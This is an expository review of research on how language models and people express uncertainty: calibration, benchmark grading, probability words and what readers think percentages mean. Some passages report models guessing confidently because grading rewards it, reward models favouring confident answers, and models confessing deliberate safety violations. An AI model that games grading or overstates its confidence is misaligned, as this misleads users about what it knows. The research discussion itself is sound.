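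The subtraction test assumes that word probabilities are a good stand-in for the model's evidence. That is doubtful for reasoning models, whose stated confidence identified correct answers better than word probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The gap appeared in both kinds of model, but the stronger conclusion, that the rest of stated confidence is unrelated to truth, depends mainly on the four models without reasoning. Commitment has some relation to truth, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

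The experiment did not cover events after the model's training cutoff. If the result also holds for those events, "I'm 90% sure they won" would be better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the team won.

### Good calibration and undetected errors

Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Yona and colleagues argue that false answers persist for this reason. In their view, models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they do not know.

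In one simulation, a model answers 25% of questions wrongly and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. It can reduce its errors by withholding its least confident answers, but getting the error rate down to 5% means discarding 52% of its correct answers. It would lose fewer correct answers at that error rate only if its confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones.

| AUC of the confidence score | Correct answers lost in cutting errors from 25% to 5% |
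| --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Less than 5% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the model in the first row initially answers 750 correctly and 250 incorrectly. The simulation appears to count errors as a share of all questions, so the target is 50 wrong answers. To reach it, the model has to withhold 390 correct answers along with 200 wrong ones, which leaves 590 questions unanswered. Of the 410 answers it still gives, 360 are correct and 50, or about 12%, are wrong.

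Real models seem to fall in the upper part of the table. Yona and colleagues report that published AUCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. One method based on agreement among repeated answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

The proposed remedy is for models to keep uncertain answers and word them as uncertain. A strict rule against errors would discard every answer with a calibrated confidence of 60%, even though 60% of those answers are right. A model that writes "I think, but I'm not sure" keeps these answers and warns the user that they may be wrong. The hedge should match the model's intrinsic uncertainty, so that "I'm confident" means it would probably give the same answer again. This is easier to achieve than truthfulness because it depends only on the model's internal state, but a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer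 would still state it confidently.

Kumaran's results suggest that stated confidence does not yet work like this, though the comparison was with word probabilities rather than agreement among repeated answers.

Some researchers object that models may contain a usable signal of truth that nobody has yet learned to extract. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal could cover every obscure fact, and note that classifiers trained to detect truth inside models often fail on new kinds of question. The objection hardly applies to last night's match, because the result did not exist when training ended and no method could find it inside the model. At best, the model can detect that it lacks the result and estimate a probability from the information it has about the two teams.

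### The argument that grading rewards guessing

A model may guess a person's birthday even when told to answer only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace such guesses to two stages of training.

Their first premise is that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text is true. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. The argument compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones, and proves that for a calibrated model

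$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

A model that can only guess at random whether a given birthday is correct will be wrong half the time, so nearly every birthday it produces will be wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once estimates the chance that the next thing will be new.

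Later training could fix this by teaching the model to abstain. The second premise is that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. The third premise is that developers choose their training data, their methods and the models they release partly to score well on these benchmarks. If all three premises hold, development favours models that guess.

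*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right should guess when its expected score is positive:

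$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

The penalty therefore determines how confident a model must be before it should guess. For a model with a 70% chance of being right about last night's match, the scores are as follows.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to guess | Average score for guessing at 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Any | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
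| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the appeal of a more cautious model. They had four models answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, check whether the two answers were consistent, and abstain if they were not. The table gives average scores without and then with this check, when the models were not told how wrong answers would be scored.

| Model | No penalty (accuracy) | Wrong answers cost 1 point |
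| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score once errors were penalized. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because the models picked the better of their two answers there instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the rule, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

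The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that benchmark grading made these models guess. Testing that would require training similar models under different grading rules. Pęzik and colleagues also found that models competing on much the same benchmarks refuse at very different rates, so developers' other choices must matter too.

Human preferences may also explain a model's stated confidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers automatically, and it learns to give such answers higher scores. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this pressure toward confident answers.

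Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their proposal. Users rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers, so a test that specifies this is less realistic. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess they won". The argument about discrimination implies a further difficulty, which is that a penalty helps a model abstain at the right times only if the model has a good estimate of $p$ for the question at hand.

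### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, developers can reward the stated probability itself. The Brier score is suitable because honesty minimises it. If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and writes a probability $q$, its expected score is

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$$

This is lowest at $q=0.7$, where it equals 0.21. Writing 100% every time would give 0.30. Training this way therefore doesn't reward exaggeration, but a model can reach 0.21 by attaching "70%" to every answer. To do better, it must generally give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, which requires some information about which answers are right.

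Another approach is to train on example replies that contain suitable hedges. Yona and colleagues point out that these examples are fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the model has learned, which differs between models and changes during training. Training a model to reply "I don't know" to a question it can answer teaches it to express false doubt. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name.

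Efforts to make models express their confidence more accurately have had mixed results so far. Yona and colleagues see promise in training on examples, using special prompts, and directly adjusting a model's internal activity. They also cite work showing that reasoning models express their confidence better, even though these models make more false statements. In another study they discuss, researchers trained models to confess their own misbehaviour. The models learned to confess deliberate safety violations, but this did not carry over to factual errors, which a model cannot confess if it has no way of detecting them.

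Kumaran suggests that rewarding better wording may not be enough. If stated confidence comes from an internal state that mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, training may have to tie that state more closely to whether the answer is correct.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it has no numbers. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and no answer some value $v$ in between, a model with a 70% chance of being right should guess when $v$ is below 0.7 and abstain when it is higher. Both cases fit the ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the model should guess.

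OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values:

- faithfulness to human intent
- harm minimisation
- honesty and transparency
- human agency
- care

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. A model without live data would therefore have to make clear that it does not know the result of last night's match. The value of human agency, which involves helping people to understand and choose for themselves, supports the same behaviour. A user who knows that "70%" is a guess can decide whether to look up the score.

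The revision also removed much of the document's detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version and is exploring training methods to help them do so.

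## How people and models translate words such as "likely" into numbers

When an AI system replies "They probably won", the reader has to infer the probability. Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if it writes "probably" when it is 60% confident and they take the word to mean 80%.

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts at the Office of National Estimates judged an attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to his *Words of Estimative Probability*.

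Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that gave each phrase a number and a margin, such as 75% for "probable", plus or minus about 12 points. It never became official. Some colleagues objected that many readers take only a general impression from a report and would miss the precise meaning. The scale was also slightly inconsistent, because it put "probably not" at 30% and listed "unlikely" as a synonym, while a note to readers put "unlikely" at about 25%. Wark's later survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

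### Typical values and spreads

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled 20 studies in which students, doctors, science writers and others gave numbers for 52 expressions. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. Adding "very" moves the number about halfway to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

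In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies and found statistically significant differences between studies for 29 of 35 expressions. This seems to conflict with the finding that averages agree across studies, but statistically significant differences can still be modest in size, so both findings can hold. Agreement between averages also hides disagreement between people. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which individual readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

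The table compares Kent's scale with averages that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled from earlier research. Each average is based on more than 700 human ratings. The last column shows how much people differ, measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average.

| Word | Kent's scale | Pooled average | Spread between people |
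| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 92% | Middle half of answers: 90–98% |
| Very likely | None | 85% | Standard deviation: 13 points |
| Likely | 75% | 66% | Standard deviation: 13 points |
| Possible | No number, on purpose | 46% | Answers cluster near 0% and near 50% |
| Unlikely | 25–30% | 20% | Standard deviation: 21 points |
| Very unlikely | None | 12% | Standard deviation: 21 points |

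The standard deviations come from *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues. Its participants read statements from intelligence reports. The range for "almost certain" comes from the University of Illinois survey *Perception of Probability Words*, which put the words in sentences about rain tomorrow (*Perception of Probability Words Dataset*). The middle half of its answers for "likely" ran from 65% to 75%. So many people read "likely to rain" in much the same way, but a substantial minority gave answers well outside that range.

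"Possible" is the least stable word because it has two ordinary meanings. In the strict sense, it rules out only certainty and impossibility. Kent wanted analysts to reserve it for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to write "serious possibility" or "barely possible". In everyday speech, it often means a low chance, which Kent put at below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Someone using the strict sense who must give a number may well choose 50 percent because it is the midpoint.

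An average of two such groups describes few of the people in either. It also depends heavily on which studies are included. For "possible", the average is 37% in Mosteller and Youtz's data and 46% in Duan and colleagues'. Adding an adjective does not solve the problem. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz about 19 phrases, taken by more than 5,000 people. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40–50% chance.

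### How researchers measure a word's meaning

Most of these figures come from a translation task, in which people see a word and give the number that fits it best. Researchers can also ask for the range of numbers a word covers, or show a number and ask which words suit it. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tried all three methods and got very similar results.

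A single best number hides the fact that a word fits some probabilities well and others only loosely. A membership function records this by giving each probability a score from 0 (the word does not fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). Wintle and colleagues built one from each person's minimum *a*, best estimate *b* and maximum *c* for a word. The score rises in a straight line from *a* to *b* and falls in a straight line from *b* to *c*:

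$$m(x)=\frac{x-a}{b-a}\ \text{ for } a\le x\le b,\qquad m(x)=\frac{c-x}{c-b}\ \text{ for } b\le x\le c$$

Suppose someone says "likely" means at least 55%, at most 90%, and ideally 70%. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the word fits, 70% scores 1, 80% scores 0.5 and 60% scores 0.33. Anything outside the range, such as 50%, scores 0.

Averaging these functions over many people gives a curve for each word, and the point where two neighbouring curves cross is the boundary between the words. If the curve for "unlikely" peaks at 20% and falls to zero at 40%, while the curve for "about even" rises from zero at 30% and peaks at 50%, they cross at 35%, and "unlikely" is the better description below that point. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used such curves to build a scale from readers' interpretations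 rather than from ranges chosen by a committee.

### Context, belief and direction

The same reader may give a word different numbers in different sentences. The number depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the event is in general. "Rain is likely" may suggest a higher number in a Lisbon December than in July, because the reader already expects rain in winter. The severity of the event also matters. For example, Wintle and colleagues note that people may read the same wording differently when it describes a chance of infection and when it describes a chance of death. Training does not reliably remove this variation, since weather forecasters who have learned fixed numbers for such words still interpret them differently when the context changes.

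Readers' beliefs can also shift the number they assign to a probability word. Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of these words in climate reports correlated with their ideology and their views on climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and people's best estimates for intelligence reports, so the effect probably depends on whether readers already hold a strong view on the subject. A loyal fan might read "they probably won" as a higher number than a neutral reader would.

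Words also differ in direction, meaning whether they draw attention to the event happening or not happening. In Duan and colleagues' table, "small chance" and "doubtful" have nearly the same average, at 29% and 25%. But "There's a small chance of rain" sounds like a reason to take an umbrella, while "It's doubtful that it will rain" sounds like a reason to leave it at home. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numbers. The psychologist Teigen uses the term "surplus" meanings for what a phrase conveys in addition to a probability.

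Kent had also noticed that an analyst who calls a 30% chance of something important "improbable" will sound much more dismissive than intended. A translation table cannot fix this, because the reader may recover the right number and still take the possibility less seriously than the analyst meant.

People's interpretations of negative words also vary more. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, answers for "unlikely" varied much more than answers for "likely". The researchers suggest that people more readily notice events that happen than events that don't, and so get less practice at judging what "unlikely" should mean.

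### Three studies of models' probability words

Language models learn words such as "likely" from human writing, so they could be expected to use them roughly as people do. Three studies have tested this, and their results appear to contradict one another.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked them to estimate how likely Sonia thought rain was, regardless of their own views. Ten models did the same task. The researchers scored each answer by the share of the human group that gave the same number for that word. The average person scored 17.6%, GPT-4 scored 24.4%, and always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 27.6%.

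Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. The scoring favors the most common answer, and the models' answers varied less than people's did, so this result does not mean that the models understood the words better.

The models did worse when they had information showing whether the statement was true. The six best models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speaker had used the same words. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. The same thing can happen when a model rewrites text. When asked for headlines about two studies that each called a conclusion "probable", ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The second headline is closer to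 the truth about vaccines, but it misreports how sure the invented scientists were. A model that summarises a forecast could misstate the forecaster's confidence in the same way.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability expressions with no speaker or statement attached. They gave each model one expression at a time and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. The models' averages ranked the expressions in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's human averages, and nearly matched those averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

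Models gave most other words somewhat higher numbers than people did. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models were about 5 points higher per word. There is only weak evidence that this upward shift is larger for negative words than for positive ones, although the paper's abstract emphasises the shift for negative words. The difference between the two shifts averaged 2.1 points, was borderline significant, and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers.

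The largest gap was for "possible", which translated to about 51 for models and 37 for people. Much of that gap may come from the choice of human benchmark, because it shrinks to about 5 points when models are compared with Duan and colleagues' human average of 46. The choice of benchmark doesn't affect the sum of the human values for "likely" and "unlikely", which is 85 in both datasets.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models use words consistently. Each model received a number, chose a word for it, and then, in a separate query, turned the word back into a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Answering "50" every time would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, had trouble with the scale and once put "impossible" at 90%.

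Duan and colleagues concluded that models use uncertainty words substantially differently from people. Their method explains most of their disagreement with more optimistic findings. They gave GPT-4o a list of uncertainty phrases and told it to use some of them in its answers to science exam questions. They then calculated which number for each phrase would best predict whether the answers containing it were correct.

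| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

These numbers are based on how GPT-4o's answers turned out, not on what number the model would give for "likely" if asked. Every fitted value that the study lists for GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/31, and the values run exactly from 0 to 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them. If so, the zero means only that "likely" ranked last among the listed phrases, not that every answer containing it was wrong. The model was also instructed to include such phrases, so it may have added them without using them to express a level of confidence.

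The three studies therefore measure different things.

| Study | Task for the model | What the number shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belem and colleagues | Judge how sure a named speaker is | How it reads other people's words |
| Petridis and colleagues | Give a number for a word on its own | The word's general meaning |
| Duan and colleagues | Answer questions using listed phrases | How often answers with that phrase are right |

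A model can do well on the first two tasks and badly on the third, just as a person can know that "very likely" means about 85% and still say it about things that happen half the time. The third task matters most to someone asking about last night's match, but Duan and colleagues' test used exam and trivia questions with known answers. None of the studies measured how often a team had won when a model without live data said it "probably" had.

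### From a model's "unlikely" to a reader's number

Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow and writes "Rain is unlikely". This is 5 points above the pooled human average for the word, in line with the shift that Petridis and colleagues found. An average reader will take the chance to be 20%. If it really does rain on a quarter of such days, someone who believes the chance is *q* has an expected Brier score of

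$$0.25\times0.75+(q-0.25)^2=0.1875+(q-0.25)^2$$

The 0.1875 is unavoidable, because it reflects the weather. The second term is the cost of the translation.

| Reader's number for "unlikely" | Error | Added to the Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 15 points | 0.0225 |
| 45% | 20 points | 0.0400 |

A 5-point error does the average reader almost no harm, although it could still change a decision that depended on it. The differences between readers do far more harm. With a standard deviation of 21 points, they add about 0.044 to the average score, nearly 18 times as much as the 5-point error adds. That spread may be too high for a plain sentence about rain, but even a spread of 10 points would add four times as much as the error.

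Retraining models to match the average human meaning of "unlikely" would help little because readers interpret the word differently. If one reader takes it to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 45%, at least one of them will misread the model's estimate.

### Printing the number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried to solve this problem with an official scale. In its reports, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

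Many readers do not follow the scale. In one study by Budescu and colleagues, participants on average read "likely" as 54% and "unlikely" as 44%, although two thirds of them had access to the definitions. Readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time when they saw no scale, 19% when they had a separate table, and 30% when the range was printed in the sentence.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 people, using the US intelligence agencies' probability scale, whose ranges do not overlap. Participants read eight statements and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers compared each person's range with the official one. If a participant gave 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

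| How the scale appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link had little effect because people rarely used it. Fewer than half of those who had it opened the table, and those who did looked at it for about two of the eight statements. An AI company that explained its model's probability words on a help page would probably have the same problem.

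The result for brackets is limited because participants could copy the range in front of them. It shows that participants took in the range, but not that they made better decisions with it. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence.

Another option is to base the scale on how people already interpret the words. Ho and colleagues built such a scale and found that it worked better than the IPCC's. But their scale still assigns one range to each word, so it cannot suit readers who interpret a word differently from the majority.

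Writers may resist adding numbers to probability words. A Canadian intelligence unit added them to its reports for eight years, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, staff objected at first that percentages might look scientifically calculated, but they grew used to the practice. The objection is stronger for a language model, which can write "25%" without having calculated anything. In "Rain is unlikely (about 25%)", the number defines "unlikely", but the reader still has to work out what the 25% is a percentage of.

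## What readers think a percentage refers to

A percentage is always a percentage of something, and forecasts rarely specify what. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants picked the best and the worst of three interpretations:

- it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region
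- it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time
- it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow

Meteorologists intend the "days" reading, which leaves open whether it will rain at all. Under the other two readings, rain is certain and only the place or time is uncertain.

About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days reading, compared with a fifth to a third of people in the European cities. Most Europeans preferred the share of time, and people in all four European cities most often chose the days reading as the worst of the three. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

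Most participants could restate 30% as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against, but they disagreed about the reference class, or what the 30% was a percentage of. Familiarity with rain probabilities explains little of this disagreement. New York's media had carried them since 1965 and Amsterdam's since 1975, yet participants in Amsterdam did no better than those in cities where people had rarely seen them. Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion, as when the Dutch weather institute's website described a 30–70% chance both as "possible" and as rain "in some places".

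### Later surveys and an objection

Later surveys found similar confusion. *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig) put the question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in 2017. Only 23% chose the days reading, while 47% chose the share of the area. Among 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% chose days and 21% chose area. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that about half the US population understands such a forecast.

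Some of the low scores reflect how researchers count the answers. *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?* (Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 274 people in and around Reading, England, and 27% chose the days reading, which is the correct one. But a third of respondents wrote their own answer, and almost all of these restated the forecast, as in "There is a 70% chance it will be dry". Such answers are true but don't show which reference class the person had in mind. Among those who picked one of the three readings, 47% picked the correct one.

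Juanchich and Sirota (2019), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, argue that the correct option for explaining a 30% chance of rain, "30% of the days like tomorrow", is badly worded. Ninety-two Americans who rated the possible readings found it the hardest to understand and imagine, and about a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. Juanchich and Sirota replaced it with "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". An ensemble is a set of slightly different computer simulations, and forecasters count how many produce rain. Of the people who picked one of the offered readings, 67% chose the correct one with the new wording, compared with 53% in an earlier study with the old wording.

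The new wording may make people look better informed than they are. In a pilot study, 29% of participants thought the percentage in this wording meant the share of forecasters who expected rain. The main test did not list that misreading as a separate answer, so someone who held it could have picked the correct option. A second question gives better evidence for the optimistic view, because 73% of participants recognised that it might not rain at all.

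### Deciding well with a misread number

Misreading a forecast does not always lead to a worse decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on a one-hour errand. The average answer was 56% among people who thought the percentage referred to days, 54% for time and 51% for area.

We can explain the small differences by working out what each reading implies. Suppose the forecast is a 30% chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow, meaning any given spot has a 30% chance of some rain during the day. In the table, we assume rain is equally likely in every hour and every district.

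| Reading of "30%" | Chance of rain during a few minutes outdoors | Chance of rain at an outdoor wedding that lasts all day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days | Less than 30% | 30% |
| Area | 30% or less | 30% |
| Time | 30% | 100% |

The readings lead to similar decisions about a short errand. For the wedding, only the time reading is a problem, because it treats rain as certain. *Not as gloomy as we thought* gives the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance to mean that it will definitely rain, postpones the harvest and loses part of the crop. The area reading can still damage the couple's trust in forecasts. Fleischhut and colleagues point out that someone who expects rain somewhere in the area will think the forecast was wrong if the whole area stays dry.

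Abraham and colleagues found that people generally made sensible choices from rain forecasts, even though many could not define the percentage. In one task, participants chose when to do an outdoor activity from five time slots, each with a chance of rain and a description such as "light" or "heavy". When the forecasts appeared in a table with percentages, about four in five people chose one of the two slots least likely to disrupt their plans. But people only need to compare the numbers to choose a slot, and a lower number means less rain however they interpret the percentage.

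*Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met Office, the UK's weather service, draws heavily on an earlier review that identified 327 studies. In nearly all the relevant studies, people made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better when forecasts included probabilities than when they didn't. These results show that people can benefit from a number they might define wrongly, but not that defining it wrongly is harmless.

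### What "85% confident" refers to

An AI system's confidence score raises the same problem, but the possible readings are different. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, some with a label such as "85%" under the answer. They interpreted the score in at least four ways, which the table applies to last night's match.

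| Reading of "85% confident" | What "They won (85% confident)" would then mean |
| --- | --- |
| The chance that the answer is right | About 85% of answers with this score are correct |
| The share of the answer that is right | Most details are correct, which makes little sense for a single fact |
| How closely the answer follows its source | The reply closely matches a published match report |
| Proof that the system has already checked | The system has looked up the result |

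The last two readings are badly wrong if the model has no live data, because it has neither a match report nor a way to check. The final one is also the most likely to stop a user from looking up the score. The participant who held it said a very confident answer meant "you double-checked, you verified", so there was no need to check again.

Several participants switched between interpretations of a percentage during the interview, which suggests people may not have a settled one for a designer to correct. Most participants preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained what they measured.

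Eight interviews can show that a reading exists, but they provide almost no evidence of how common it is. One of the eight participants expressed the "already checked" reading. Even if the eight had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to just over 50%. The interviews may also have missed other readings, since 43% of random samples of eight would include nobody with a reading that 10% of users hold. The participants were all under 30, and one mock-up explained that the score reflected the quality of the sources, which may have encouraged participants to think the percentage referred to sources. Warren and colleagues' larger survey and experiment measured checking habits and trust, not what people thought the percentage meant.

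### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

Readers may also take a percentage to describe different kinds of uncertainty. Psychologists call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from missing knowledge about something knowable, and "aleatory" when it comes from chance, as with a future coin toss. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama called it "a 55/45 situation", but bin Laden was either there or not, so the uncertainty was epistemic.

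Uncertainty about most events comes from both missing knowledge and chance. Before a football match, the result depends partly on things an expert could know, such as the strength of the teams, and partly on chance. After the match, any remaining uncertainty comes only from not knowing the result.

In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) argue that English speakers use "I'm 70% sure" mainly to express missing knowledge and "I think there's a 70% chance" mainly to express randomness. They collected 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of *New York Times* articles. Speakers used words such as "chance" or "likely" in 71% of statements about the future, but in only 45% of those about the past. In the rest, they used "sure", "confident" or "certain".

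Listeners notice the difference too. In one experiment, students read pairs of statements such as Colin's "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and Shane's "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament". They decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of everyone in the tournament. Most matched Colin with his own skill and Shane with the whole field. Over ten such pairs, students gave the predicted answer 7.8 times on average, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

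The wording can also change which evidence people use. Another 299 students estimated how likely it was that their friend Tom had worn a cap the day before. They knew how often Tom wore one, and they had either a vague or a clearer impression of having seen him in one. Some completed the sentence "I am __% sure" and the others "I'd say there is a __% chance". The two groups gave similar numbers overall, but the impression of having seen the cap affected the "sure" answers more, while Tom's habits affected the "chance" answers more.

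Applied to the two running examples, these results suggest the following interpretations.

| Wording | Rain in Lisbon tomorrow | Last night's match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm 70% sure" | The speaker knows something about tomorrow's weather in particular | The speaker half remembers the result or has heard something about it |
| "There's a 70% chance" | It rains on about 70% of days like this | Teams like this win about 70% of such matches |

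When a model without live data is asked about a finished match, "70% sure they won" is misleading because it suggests a faint memory of the result, which the model doesn't have. "A 70% chance" suits its evidence better, since the estimate can only come from general information about the teams. But that wording sounds odd once the match is over, and a reader might think it hasn't been played yet.

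People tend to switch from "chance" to "sure" once an event is over, and a model trained on human writing may do the same. People often have more information by then, but a model without live data has the same information the day after a match as the day before, so the change in wording would suggest knowledge it does not have.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI systems. Ülkümen and colleagues left out newspaper statements that came from machines or algorithms, and their experiment on listeners used human speakers. The students also saw both wordings side by side, which made the contrast obvious, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only one.

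### "Fifty-fifty" as an admission of ignorance

A 50% can be a real estimate, but people also use it to mean "I don't know". Fleischhut and colleagues found signs of this when they asked their German respondents how many of 10 summer thunderstorms predicted for the next day fail to arrive, and how many of 10 thunderstorms that do occur had not been predicted. An unusually large number of people answered five.

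To estimate how many people who answered five meant "I don't know", the researchers assumed that genuine fives would be about as common as the average of fours and sixes. For example, if 10% of people answered four and 6% answered six, about 8% should answer five, and any fives above that would count as "I don't know". By this method, 14% of all respondents used "50%" to mean "I don't know" on the first question and 12% on the second. These figures may be too high, because the method cannot distinguish people who didn't know from people who prefer the middle of the scale.

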